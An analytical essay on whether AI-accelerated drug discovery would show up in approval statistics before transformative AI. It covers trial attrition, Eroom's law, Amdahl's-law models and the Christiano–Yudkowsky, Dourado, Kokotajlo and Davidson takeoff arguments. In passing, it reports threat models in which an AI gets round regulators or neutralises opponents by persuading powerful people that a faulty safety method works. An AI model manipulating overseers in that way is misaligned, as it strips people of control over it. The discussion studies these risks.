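# Would AI-accelerated science show up in measurable output before transformative AI?

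## The question and how a new drug is developed

AI-accelerated science is research that moves faster, costs less or succeeds more often because scientists use artificial intelligence. People who forecast the course of AI disagree about whether such a speed-up would appear in public statistics, such as counts of new medicines or papers, before AI transforms the whole economy. If it would, those statistics could give early warning of the transformation, but otherwise flat statistics should not reassure anyone.

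By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and they could design new proteins that bind to chosen targets in the laboratory. But as of October 2026 no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The candidate closest to approval, a psoriasis drug named zasocitinib, should get its decision in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is doubtful. An AI-discovered drug is one whose biological target, molecule or use researchers chose with substantial help from AI, but AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* points out that nobody has settled how much help is enough.

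One reading of this record is the headline of an article by the journalists Primack and Rychlewski (2026), *AI is not yet driving drug development*. Another is that AI already helps a good deal, but so early in the process that approvals cannot yet reflect it. Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi lean towards the second reading in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. They begin with the AI company Anthropic's promise of tools that could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If that pace held from idea to pharmacy, a process of 10 to 15 years would take little more than one. They don't expect this, because AI does little to shorten the work of proving that a medicine helps patients.

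### Transformative AI, takeoff and the case for looking at medicines

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and many writers identify it by a large jump in economic growth. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. A takeoff is slow if large visible effects come before the overwhelming ones, and fast if they do not (one formal version compares how quickly world output doubles). Even a slow takeoff could finish within a few years. Automated research is research, including research on AI itself, in which AI systems do most of the work that scientists or engineers used to do.

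Science could speed up before everything else changes because companies sell AI systems as they improve. Well before any system can do a chemist's whole job, a weaker one can do part of it, such as searching the literature or proposing molecules, and chemists will pay for that. Much research is also desk work, which software can do sooner than work on building sites or hospital wards. On this view, there should be several years when laboratories produce noticeably more while the rest of the economy looks much as it did.

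The expectation can fail in at least two ways. Help with part of a job may add little if the rest limits how fast the job gets done. AI companies might also automate their own research first and reach overwhelming capability before slower sciences can finish a single project with the new tools.

Drug development is an unusually good place to look for an effect of AI on science, because its output is easy to count. Most science has no natural unit of output, since papers vary widely in importance and hardly anyone records what they cost. A new medicine, however, needs a regulator's approval, and the regulator counts those approvals. A novel drug approval is the FDA's approval of a drug that it had never approved before and that nobody had marketed in the United States. Drug companies also publish their research spending, trials have start and end dates, and the record goes back to the middle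 of the twentieth century. But drug development is among the slowest kinds of research, so a clear jump in approvals would be strong evidence that AI is speeding up science, while a lack of change would, for now, be much weaker evidence that it isn't.

### Finding a molecule

Suppose a company wants a pill for an inflammatory disease. Its scientists first need a target, which is usually a protein whose activity the drug should change. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* (2025) explains that genetic or biochemical evidence normally links the protein to the disease. The scientists must then validate the target by confirming that the protein takes part in the disease and that interfering with it would help patients. A mistake here is expensive because it can stay hidden for years. A molecule that acts perfectly on the wrong protein may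 pass every laboratory test and still not help patients.

The next step is to find a molecule that binds the target, called a "hit". Szalay reports in *AI in drug discovery*, an essay for the OECD, that laboratories can screen hundreds of thousands to millions of small molecules within days, but good starting points remain hard to find because there may be around 10^60 possible drug-like chemicals. A typical hit works only at micromolar concentrations and tends to affect other proteins too. According to *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies* (2023), chemists then alter the hit step by step, aiming for a "lead" that is reasonably selective and active at nanomolar concentrations. A nanomole is a thousandth of a micromole, so potency can improve greatly.

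The chemists then go through further rounds of designing a variant, making it, testing it and studying the result. The molecule has to be potent, dissolve, get into the bloodstream and last long enough in the body to act, and a change that improves one of these properties often harms another.

The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* puts the usual length of discovery at about six years. *DrugGym* (2024), a paper on simulating drug discovery programmes by computer, gives a lower figure. It reports that reaching a candidate for animal testing can take more than 4.5 years and costs $13.5 million on average, and that half of all programmes never reach one. The two estimates may measure from different starting points, since work on a target can go on for years before a company sets up a formal programme.

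The candidate then enters preclinical testing in cells and animals, where scientists check whether it is poisonous, at what dose, and whether it helps animals with a disease like the one it is meant to treat. *The Scientist* puts this stage at two to three years. *A Guide to In Silico Drug Design* (2022) cites a similar estimate, by the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, of 31.2 months from first synthesis of the molecule to first test in a human, based on 106 drugs from ten companies. Companies have little reason to publicise candidates that fail in animals, so the success rate for this stage is less certain than those for human trials.

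### Testing it in people

Human testing has three phases. Phase I tests safety and dose in a few people. Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug works in patients. Phase III compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo in a group large enough to confirm the benefit and reveal less common side effects. The company then applies for approval, and FDA staff review the evidence and decide.

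The trial sizes and lengths below come from the FDA's public guide, as AIAIAI.FYI reproduces it, and the length of review comes from The Scientist. The table gives two sets of phase success rates, meaning the share of drugs entering a phase that go on to the next. One column has the round numbers in the FDA's guide. The other has rates from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, which Chancellor (2024) calculated for Citeline, a company that sells data on drug pipelines.

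| Stage | People | Usual length | Share moving on, FDA guide | Share moving on, Chancellor, 2014–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | about 25–30% | 55.0% |
| Regulatory review | – | 6 to 12 months | – | 91.8% |

Chancellor's figures deserve more weight because they rest on 10,954 development programmes, each testing one drug against one disease. Multiplied together, they give a programme entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of approval. Of 100 such programmes, about 47 reach Phase II, 13 reach Phase III, and 7 reach the regulator. Most of the failures that use up a lot of time and money happen in Phase II, where the company first finds out whether it chose the right target.

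The gap between the two Phase I figures reflects a decline over time. Chancellor found that the Phase I success rate fell from above 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% by 2021–23. Companies once used Phase I mainly to check safety in healthy volunteers. They now increasingly enrol patients, look for early signs of benefit and drop weak candidates before paying for larger trials. Part of the fall therefore reflects a stricter test, although success rates in Phases II and III also declined.

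The usual lengths of the three phases add up to roughly seven years at most, but actual programmes take longer. Brian O'Dwyer, an executive at IQVIA, which runs clinical trials and sells health data, reports in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Much of the difference is waiting. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the intervals between trials had grown by three months. Companies use those intervals to read results, decide whether to go on and prepare the next trial. Better molecules would not shorten them, though quicker decisions could.

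A new drug takes about 14 years to go from idea to launch, including 8 to 10 years between the first human dose and approval, according to *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025).

### Three measures of progress

R&D productivity is research output per unit of spending. For medicines, this usually means new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars. That number halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a decline known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards, after the law that describes the steady improvement of computer chips). *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026) puts the total fall at roughly eighty-fold, or a little over six halvings.

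The same review attributes about three quarters of the cost of a new drug to spending on other candidates that failed. At Chancellor's rates, a company must put about 15 programmes into Phase I to get one approval. Cheaper discovery therefore moves this measure only modestly unless the molecules it yields also fail less often. Productivity is also an awkward gauge of new tools because each year's approvals come from projects that began long before, while the spending is that year's. If companies raise their budgets to pursue a promising method, measured productivity falls at first, even if the method works.

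Clinical attrition, the failure of drug candidates during human trials, is the second measure. Chancellor's figures put it at 93.3%. Successive studies in the same series put overall success at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016, 7.9% in 2021 and 6.7% in 2024. But *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) reported 13.8%, based on more than 406,000 trial entries covering some 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. Schuhmacher and colleagues consider the common method of multiplying phase-to-phase success rates biased, and instead divide approvals by the number of drugs that entered Phase I. *Need for NAMs* (2026), a review of failure rates since 1963, drew on 25 publications whose samples ranged from 58 compounds to 21,143. Whether a group of drugs beats "the industry average" therefore depends heavily on which average the comparison uses.

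A rising failure rate isn't necessarily bad news, either. Chancellor mentions the view that companies that never failed would only copy existing drugs, and that lower success may partly reflect bolder attempts to treat diseases such as Alzheimer's.

The third measure is time to approval, a kind of cycle time, which is the time a project takes to pass through a stage or the whole process. It can change independently of attrition. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry held steady in 2025 while development grew longer. Time to approval also varies a lot from year to year. It rose by more than a year between 2024 and 2025, so ordinary variation could easily hide a saving of a few months from a new tool.

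Economists call a measure leading if it moves before the change they care about and lagging if it moves only afterwards. Drug approvals lag by many years. A drug approved in late 2026 after ten years of clinical development entered human trials around 2016, and if its preclinical work took as long as in DiMasi's sample, chemists first made the molecule around 2014. The number of new candidates entering Phase I responds much sooner to a change in how chemists work, and the time chemists need to turn a hit into a candidate responds sooner still. But these early measures don't show whether the candidates work in patients, so a laboratory that doubles its output of candidates may only be doubling the number that will fail in Phase II.

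## Arguments over whether science would speed up visibly first

A lagging measure such as drug approvals can warn of transformative AI only if the transformation takes longer than the lag. People who argue about this mostly discuss economic growth, but several use medicine as an example, and nearly all assume something about how long a discovery takes to become a product.

### Weaker AI before stronger AI

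The best-known case for early, visible effects comes from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over a full four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and many forecasters adopted this as the definition of a slow takeoff. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate that followed. That is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, so Christiano is predicting several years of growth at six or seven times the current rate.

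Christiano's argument has two main premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly weaker AI before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful one. The second is that the weaker AI will already be enormously useful, because investors will have paid its designers to make it useful. His conclusion also requires the weaker AI to arrive years, rather than weeks, before the stronger one. He thinks it will, because when many well-funded companies compete, none of them can easily find a large improvement that the others have missed.

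Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, rejects the second premise. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas AI companies aim directly at usefulness.

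Even if Christiano is right about the technology, growth statistics might not show it. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. The AI part can grow steadily for years but remain too small to affect the total until shortly before it becomes most of the total. A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, considers the simple case in which AI output just adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, because the total then grows from two units to four. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to match human output, which nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth takes it past double. This therefore just barely counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year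 doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people, and the economy would have grown by only about a quarter over the previous four years.

The reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from 30% when Christiano wrote *Takeoff speeds*, with most of that on cases close to the boundary. It also lists reasons why the real takeoff should be slower than the simple sum implies. One is that people and AI are complements, so they produce more together than the two would separately. An AI that proposes molecules can be worth a good deal if chemists make them and hospitals test them, but very little otherwise. This dependence also limits how much the AI can add while hospital testing stays slow.

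World output could double in four years without any rise in drug approvals. When Yudkowsky asked which industries would be free to grow so fast, Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and the contents of data centres, but not drugs. Drugs now spend eight to ten years in human trials, so a molecule that AI designed at the start of a four-year doubling would still be in trials at the end of it. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one, which allows more time, but probably not enough for many drugs to get from idea to launch.

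I think Christiano's argument implies a large early improvement in the first stages of drug development, such as chemists turning hits into candidates faster. Approvals would rise before transformative AI only if trials became much quicker or AI became useful to chemists well before it became useful to almost everyone else.

### Design time and waiting time

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting flat statistics is partly a claim about medicine. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote in 2021, and the rest is "bureaucratic time", so designing one in an hour would help hardly anyone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

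1. Design already takes so little time that faster design changes almost nothing.
2. The remaining time is mostly waiting for permission, and AI cannot shorten it until it is powerful enough to get round the people who give permission.
3. An AI that powerful can also take over the world, and it will arrive suddenly.

Yudkowsky compares AI to a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently just below and just above the point where the chain reaction sustains itself. In 2021 he mainly expected output to stay on trend, growing about 5% a year, and then for AI to kill everyone within seconds.

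The first premise is true of some vaccines and false of most drugs. Vaccine designers often have a good idea which protein of a new virus to target, and during a pandemic it takes only months to see whether vaccinated people fall ill less often. Designers of Alzheimer's drugs don't know which protein to target. By Chancellor's figures, 72% of drug programmes that enter Phase II go no further, many of them because the drug does too little for patients. Better targets would prevent some of those failures.

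If AI raised the Phase II success rate from 28% to 56% and changed nothing else, the chance that a programme entering Phase I ends in approval would double, from 6.7% to 13.4%. A few years later the number of approvals would double too, without regulators working any faster. So the Phase II success rate of AI-discovered drugs is probably the most direct test of Yudkowsky's argument as it applies to medicines.

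The second premise lumps together delays that have different causes. The FDA's review takes six to twelve months out of a decade of drug development. Companies spend much of the rest finding patients, treating them and waiting for results. A cancer trial that measures survival has to wait until enough patients have died. Political will can't change that, although a regulator could agree to accept an earlier sign of benefit. If most of the delay is biological, even an AI that could persuade every official would have to wait.

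In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2025) writes that AI might design promising drugs in hours, but that synthesising them and testing them in mice and humans will take years. He describes this delay without blaming regulators, and expects robotic laboratories and "digital twins" (computer models of a patient or an organ) to shorten some of the steps. He contrasts drugs with mathematics, where checking an idea is quick. In late 2025 he thought it possible that AI would completely change how mathematicians work within a couple of years. The contrast between AI's recent proofs and its still unapproved drugs supports his view that AI's gains appear first where checking is quick. But it doesn't favour either side of the takeoff debate, since Yudkowsky and Christiano would both expect it.

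Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything observable on which they disagreed. Christiano proposed a year of 10% growth in world output before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario if it clearly came from AI spreading through the economy and wasn't a rebound from a pandemic. He also said he wouldn't be very surprised if AI earned a lot of money in lightly regulated fields such as software. According to Astral Codex Ten, they eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025, but that bet was about AI's abilities rather than economic output.

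Drug approvals would be a better test of Yudkowsky's position than world output is. Medicine is one of the industries in which he is most confident that cleverness alone does not produce results, so a large AI-driven rise in approvals before transformative AI would be strong evidence against his position. Flat approvals would be only weak evidence for it, because Christiano's view also allows them.

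### Costs that better ideas don't reduce

The economist Eli Dourado's forecast resembles Yudkowsky's, but without the catastrophe. In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), he asked what holds back productivity in four large sectors of the American economy. In housing he blames land-use policy, and in energy the permits, lawsuits and public opposition that delay new projects. His examples from transport include the ban on supersonic flight over land and resistance to smaller train crews. In health, he thinks AI could help most by making it cheaper to bring drugs to market, but he sees the cost of clinical trials as the obstacle.

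If AI can't remove the main obstacles in the largest sectors, it can't speed up the whole economy much, however good it gets. Dourado points out that computers, the internet and smartphones didn't remove them. American productivity grew quickly between 1995 and 2005 but slowly afterwards, even as smartphones spread. He expects AI to transform the media, which need no permits, but they make up perhaps 2% of world output.

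Economists have a more general version of this argument. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes the Baumol effect, in which services such as health care stay important but are hard to make more efficient. As other things get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on these services, so the slow sectors weigh more on total growth. The article also cites work by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who apply similar reasoning to research. Producing an idea takes several steps, and automating most of them can have a very different effect from automating all of them. In drug development, if AI made discovery almost free, trials would become almost the whole cost, and further improvements in discovery would save almost nothing.

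How soon that happens depends on what trials cost. Dourado takes from the health news site STAT the figure that cost per patient has risen from $10,000 to $500,000. At the lower price a trial with 1,000 patients costs $10 million, and at the higher one $500 million. I doubt that the higher price is typical of large trials, since a Phase III trial with 3,000 people would then cost $1.5 billion. But even a much smaller rise could swamp savings in the laboratory. *DrugGym* put the average cost of reaching a candidate for animal testing at $13.5 million. If AI reduced that to zero, the saving on one programme would pay for 27 patients at Dourado's higher price. (The saving per approved drug would be larger, because each success also has to pay for many failures.)

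On Dourado's view, AI could produce many more drug candidates while approvals per dollar stayed flat. Approvals per dollar might even fall if companies paid for trials of all the extra candidates and those candidates were no better than the old ones.

How much AI could cut the cost of trials depends on why they are expensive. Dourado attributes most of the increase to dysfunction within the industry, not to the regulator. If companies run trials badly, AI might help them find patients, choose hospitals and do the paperwork, and cost per patient should start to fall. AI will make little difference to expenses the law requires until somebody changes the law. Trial budgets could show which explanation is more accurate.

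### Would patients or governments push regulators aside?

One reply to both Yudkowsky and Dourado is that rules change once they cause large enough losses. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano accepted that some jurisdictions might refuse to build things, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. A country that approved good drugs quickly would attract patients and companies, and other countries would feel pressure to copy it. Voters might also press for change if AI produced a safe cure for a common and miserable disease and they couldn't get it.

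Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't describe our world. The rich countries all restrict immigration, he says, although opening their borders would greatly increase world output, and their regulators almost all make the same mistakes. He also points to the pandemic, when governments let the FDA move slowly and didn't rush to build more vaccine factories. But the first Covid vaccines still reached the public within a year of their design, much faster than normal, which suggests that some of the "bureaucratic time" can disappear in an emergency.

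But public pressure may come too late to give early warning. Patients can't demand a cure until someone has shown that it works, which usually takes at least a Phase II trial. So the pressure would build only after several AI-discovered drugs had done well in patients. Politicians would then change the rules, and approvals would jump after that. If takeoff lasts a few years, there may not be time for all of this. And if another country changed its rules first, its approvals would rise before American ones, so a count of FDA approvals would miss the start.

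Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggests that superhuman AI might itself convince regulators, in good faith, to let people use it more widely so that it can cure diseases. That could well happen, but too late to be a warning of superhuman AI.

### When the danger comes before the growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, thinks that output is the wrong thing to watch, whether or not research would speed it up. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he asked when people would reach the "point of no return", after which they have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return both follow from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones and after different delays. There is no reason to expect them to happen at the same time unless someone can show that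 the two delays match.

He thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely to come first, though he is careful not to say that it must. Speeding up the world economy involves designing new products, building factories and competing with established firms. An AI that wanted control might only have to neutralise its opponents, for example by persuading powerful people that a faulty safety method worked. He offers a historical parallel. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. (He also warns against relying much on such analogies.)

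In one of his scenarios, an R&D tool "sonic boom", research tools improve so fast that by the time one invention has raised growth above 3% a year, several generations of better inventions exist, and one of them is dangerous enough to bring about the point of no return. Drug approvals are an extreme case of this delay, since each one reflects the tools that chemists had more than a decade earlier. If those tools are improving quickly, approvals reflect a stage of AI that ended long ago.

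In the second scenario, companies invent robots and self-driving cars but need several years to build enough of them to affect the economy. In the meantime, somebody creates a much more powerful AI, and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30% in between. Kokotajlo still calls this a slow takeoff because people would have had plenty of other signs, including weaker AI systems making huge profits, visibly accelerating research, and smaller accidents to learn from. He thinks the market value of the leading AI companies is a significantly better guide than world output.

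He also describes a reverse case, in which the first human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It passes the point of no return but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Drug companies would have little use for it as a chemist, since 2,000 hours of its work would cost $20 million, more than the average programme spends to reach a candidate.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come first. He replies that a noticeable acceleration might require AI to do perhaps 30% of all human tasks, which could easily include the dangerous ones. I find this convincing for world output but less so for a single science. AI could double the output of medicinal chemists while doing a tiny share of the world's work, so a sector's statistics could rise long before the economy's. That is a good reason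 to look at individual sciences, but probably not at drug approvals, unless the delay before approval is shorter than it looks.

### If AI research speeds up first

Davidson expects little warning from medicine because he thinks AI will speed up AI research before anything else. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by economic value, to when it could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that using AI for a task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation, whether or not companies actually use it.

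The framework treats progress as growth in "effective compute", which Open Philanthropy defines as physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do everything needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do 20%. He expected the effective compute of the largest training runs to grow by more than five times a year during takeoff, and perhaps by a hundred times. At five times a year, a factor of 10,000 takes a little under six years, and at a hundred times it takes two. His probabilities, on the condition that AI able to do all cognitive work arrives by 2100, were:

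| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | World economy | AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Davidson made these forecasts in 2023 and said then that they weren't robust. When he assumed that much less computing power was required, he put the chance of the world economy taking off in under three years at about 70%. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares the result to skiing down Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly lower than the last but the descent is still dangerous.

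Takeoff is slower in the right-hand column because it is measured from an earlier point. Davidson expects AI to be able to do 20% of AI research before it can do 20% of the world's other cognitive work. There is plenty of data on writing code, and AI research rarely involves handling physical objects and faces few regulations. AI researchers also know their own jobs better than anyone else's, so they'll automate those first. Davidson expects AI to have sped up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 by the time it can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks.

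Testing whether a drug is safe and effective has almost none of the features that Davidson says make a task easy for AI, which include results that are easy to check, plenty of training data and limited damage from mistakes. Designing the molecule has some of them.

His estimates implied about an 80% chance that the takeoff in capabilities would take less than the ten years that drugs now spend in clinical development. He guessed that going from deploying AI in 20% of economic tasks to deploying it in more than 95% would take around ten years, compared with about three for the capability, because organisations adapt slowly, workers resist and people are cautious. Since that is roughly as long as drugs spend in clinical development, approvals might begin to climb towards the end of deployment.

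The main weakness in applying this to medicines is that drug companies don't need general AI. A specialised program that predicts how molecules bind can help a chemist years before any system can do 20% of the world's cognitive work. Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700 with methods that came nowhere near replacing human thought. If specialised tools made drugs noticeably better in the early 2020s, approvals could rise during the takeoff he describes, or even before it. Judging whether they did requires evidence about drugs and has little to do with general AI.

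### What each argument implies for medicines

Several more years of flat approvals would fit almost every position in this debate, so they can't settle much. The positions differ more on what would make approvals rise, and researchers can check some of those claims much sooner.

| Argument | Early measures, such as candidates entering trials | Approvals before transformative AI | What evidence could check |
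|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: weaker AI has large effects first | Large early rise | Rise if trials shorten or AI helps chemists early enough | Whether AI that can't replace scientists already makes them much more productive |
| Yudkowsky: design isn't the obstacle | May rise | Stay on trend | Whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often in Phase II |
| Dourado: trials hold back productivity | May rise | Flat per dollar | Whether AI lowers the cost of a trial per patient |
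| Reply: regulators give way | Rise, followed by good Phase II results | Rise, perhaps first outside the United States | Whether rules change soon after strong trial results |
| Kokotajlo: danger may precede growth | May rise quickly | May rise too late to warn anyone | Whether AI tools improve greatly within the time one drug takes |
| Davidson: AI research speeds up first | Rise after AI research does | Probably little change | Whether AI speeds up AI research more than it speeds up chemistry |

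## A model of how faster research reaches drug approvals

This section uses simple arithmetic to estimate how much drug approvals could rise if discovery sped up, and how long the rise would take to appear. Numbers without a named source are round figures for illustration only.

### Speeding up one stage

Suppose a drug takes 15 years from idea to approval, with five years before the first human dose and ten years of trials and review. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, that part shrinks to six months and the whole project takes 10.5 years, which is only 1.43 times as fast.

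The same calculation works for any project whose steps follow one another. If a share s of the total time goes on work that becomes k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

For the drug, s is one third and k is ten. However large k gets, the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − s), which for the drug is 1.5. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs on many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people who work with AI agents, where the part that stays slow is the thinking that is new enough to need a human.

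Most of the time saved comes from the first increases in discovery speed. Doubling the speed saves 2.5 years, and going from double to tenfold saves another two. Any improvement beyond tenfold, even to instant discovery, saves at most six months more. According to Santoro (2026), writing for the economics site ProMarket, the AI drug company Insilico Medicine reports a speedup between double and tenfold. It says it went from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for its first safety tests in about 18 months, when the same work traditionally took four to six years. If every drug company could do that, the total would fall from 15 years to 11.5. Doubling the speed of trials and review instead would save more, cutting the total to ten years.

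*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a similar example from chip design. If engineers spend 20% of a project generating a design, a tool that does this 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast. Real workflows are not serial, as the paper notes, and this is also true of drug development. Chemists may work on a backup molecule while the first one is in trials, and finishing the backup sooner does not speed up the first. The formula also takes s as fixed, but a tool that helps with several stages accelerates a larger share of the work.

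### The delay before approvals respond

A molecule that chemists design in 2026 still has to go through animal testing. In this model, human trials begin one year to 31 months later. The upper figure is the time DiMasi and colleagues found between first synthesis and first human dose. Clinical development then takes ten years, the median that IQVIA reports for 2025. On that schedule the FDA would approve the drug between 2037 and 2039.

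Nearly all the drugs that the FDA approves before the mid-2030s are therefore already in trials or about to enter them, which is too late for better design to help. A similar delay applies to AI tools that are already several years old. According to a 2022 paper that Szalay cites, the first drugs aimed at targets found by AI had only just entered human trials. At the median pace, any that succeed would win approval around 2032.

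The rise would also be gradual, because some drugs take much longer than others. Suppose AI doubles the number of good molecules that reach their first human dose each year, starting in 2028. If a third of drugs take seven years from first dose to approval, a third take ten and a third take thirteen, approvals would be up by a third in 2035, by two thirds in 2038, and would double by 2041.

The fast third also distorts any early measure of time to approval. In 2035 the only approved drugs from the 2028 group would be those that took seven years, so the group would look three years faster than the industry even if its eventual average was the same. Anyone who compared only approved drugs would mistake this for an effect of AI.

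### Speed is different from volume

Faster discovery doesn't by itself mean more drugs each year. The model assumes an industry that starts 100 projects a year, counting only those that will reach human trials. Discovery takes five years, so 500 projects are under way at any time and 100 finish discovery each year. From January 2026, discovery takes six months for new projects, while older ones continue at the old pace.

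From the middle of 2026 until the end of 2030, both old and new projects are finishing, so 200 candidates a year enter trials instead of 100, for a total of 450 extra candidates. In 2031 the old projects run out, and the number drops back to 100 a year, although discovery is still ten times as fast as before. The industry now has only 50 projects under way instead of 500, because the other 450 finished early and became the extra candidates.

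If one candidate in ten wins approval after ten years of trials, approvals go from 10 a year to 20 a year between 2036 and 2041, and then back to 10. Somebody who looked only at approvals might conclude in 2042 that AI had stopped working. (Drug companies might never pay to test the extra candidates at all, in which case approvals would hardly move.)

For a lasting rise in approvals, companies have to start more projects. They could hire more scientists, but large groups are hard to run well. *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline* starts from the estimate that scientists work at 75% efficiency in a group of 20 and at 50% in a group of 40. Doubling the group would then add only a third more useful work. It is cheaper to free the same scientists sooner for new projects. If each project occupies its team for six months instead of five years, the same staff can start 1,000 projects a year instead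 of 100. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes this point with Gustafson's law, which answers Amdahl's law by assuming that people use extra computing power to do more work in the same time instead of the same work in less time.

Those 1,000 candidates a year would all need trials, though, and the number that companies can afford depends on what the trials cost.

### The productivity equation

Paul and colleagues published a model of R&D productivity in 2010 that combines success rates, times and costs for every stage from target to launch. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020), in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*, explain that the data came from 13 large drug companies and from the internal records of Eli Lilly. The main quantities in a model of this kind fit into one line:

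P ∝ (WIP × p × V) / (CT × C)

P is productivity, and ∝ means "is proportional to". WIP (work in progress) is the number of projects under way, p is the probability that a project ends in an approved drug, and V is the value of that drug. CT (cycle time) is the number of years a project takes, and C is the cost of one project.

WIP divided by CT gives the number of projects that finish each year. In the industry above, 500 projects of five years each gave 100 a year. Multiplying that number by p gives approvals, and multiplying approvals by V gives value. *R&D Implementation in a Department of Laboratory Medicine and Pathology* distinguishes efficiency, meaning how many drugs a company gets for its money, from effectiveness, meaning how much those drugs improve patients' lives. Approval statistics leave out V, so a cure and a minor variant of an old pill each count as one approval.

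P in this equation is yearly output relative to the cost of one project, which differs from approvals per dollar. If a company doubles its number of projects, P doubles, but so does the company's spending. Dividing approvals by total spending cancels WIP and CT and leaves p/C. Eroom's law is about approvals per dollar, which faster research improves only by making projects cheaper or more likely to succeed.

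A longer drug project costs more, partly because the company pays staff every month and partly because money spent on the project can't earn a return elsewhere. At a 10% annual return, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $259 million at approval, while the same sum spent five years before counts as $161 million. Analysts call spending adjusted in this way the capitalised cost.

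Roland and Baker, in *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, broadly follow Paul and colleagues' method. For each of 14 large companies, they calculated how many candidates the company needs in each phase to get one approval, multiplied by the cost per candidate, and capitalised the result. The median was $3.1 billion per approval in 2017–21, down from $4.0 billion in 2012–16.

They then changed one input at a time. Cutting two months from one company's average trial saved $145 million per approval, and bringing its slow Phase II down to the median length saved $231 million. For another company, raising a poor Phase II success rate to the median saved $1.3 billion. The companies had different weaknesses, so these figures don't compare speed and success directly, but the gap is large. *AI in Drug R&D*, by Shaywitz (2026), describes a fairer comparison. He and colleagues modelled equal improvements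 in speed, cost and success, and found that clinical success, especially around Phase II, mattered most. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2020) had similarly concluded that good decisions about which compound to take forward matter more than speed or cost.

### One hundred candidates

Paul and colleagues' success rates are more favourable than Chancellor's recent figures, but they also cover the stages before human trials, so we can use them to follow a group of drugs from target to approval. Of projects that begin with a target, 80% find a hit, 75% of those yield a lead, 85% of leads survive optimisation and 69% of the resulting candidates pass preclinical testing. About 35% of projects therefore reach human trials. The success rates from there are 54% in Phase I, 34% in Phase II, 70% in Phase III and 91% in regulatory review.

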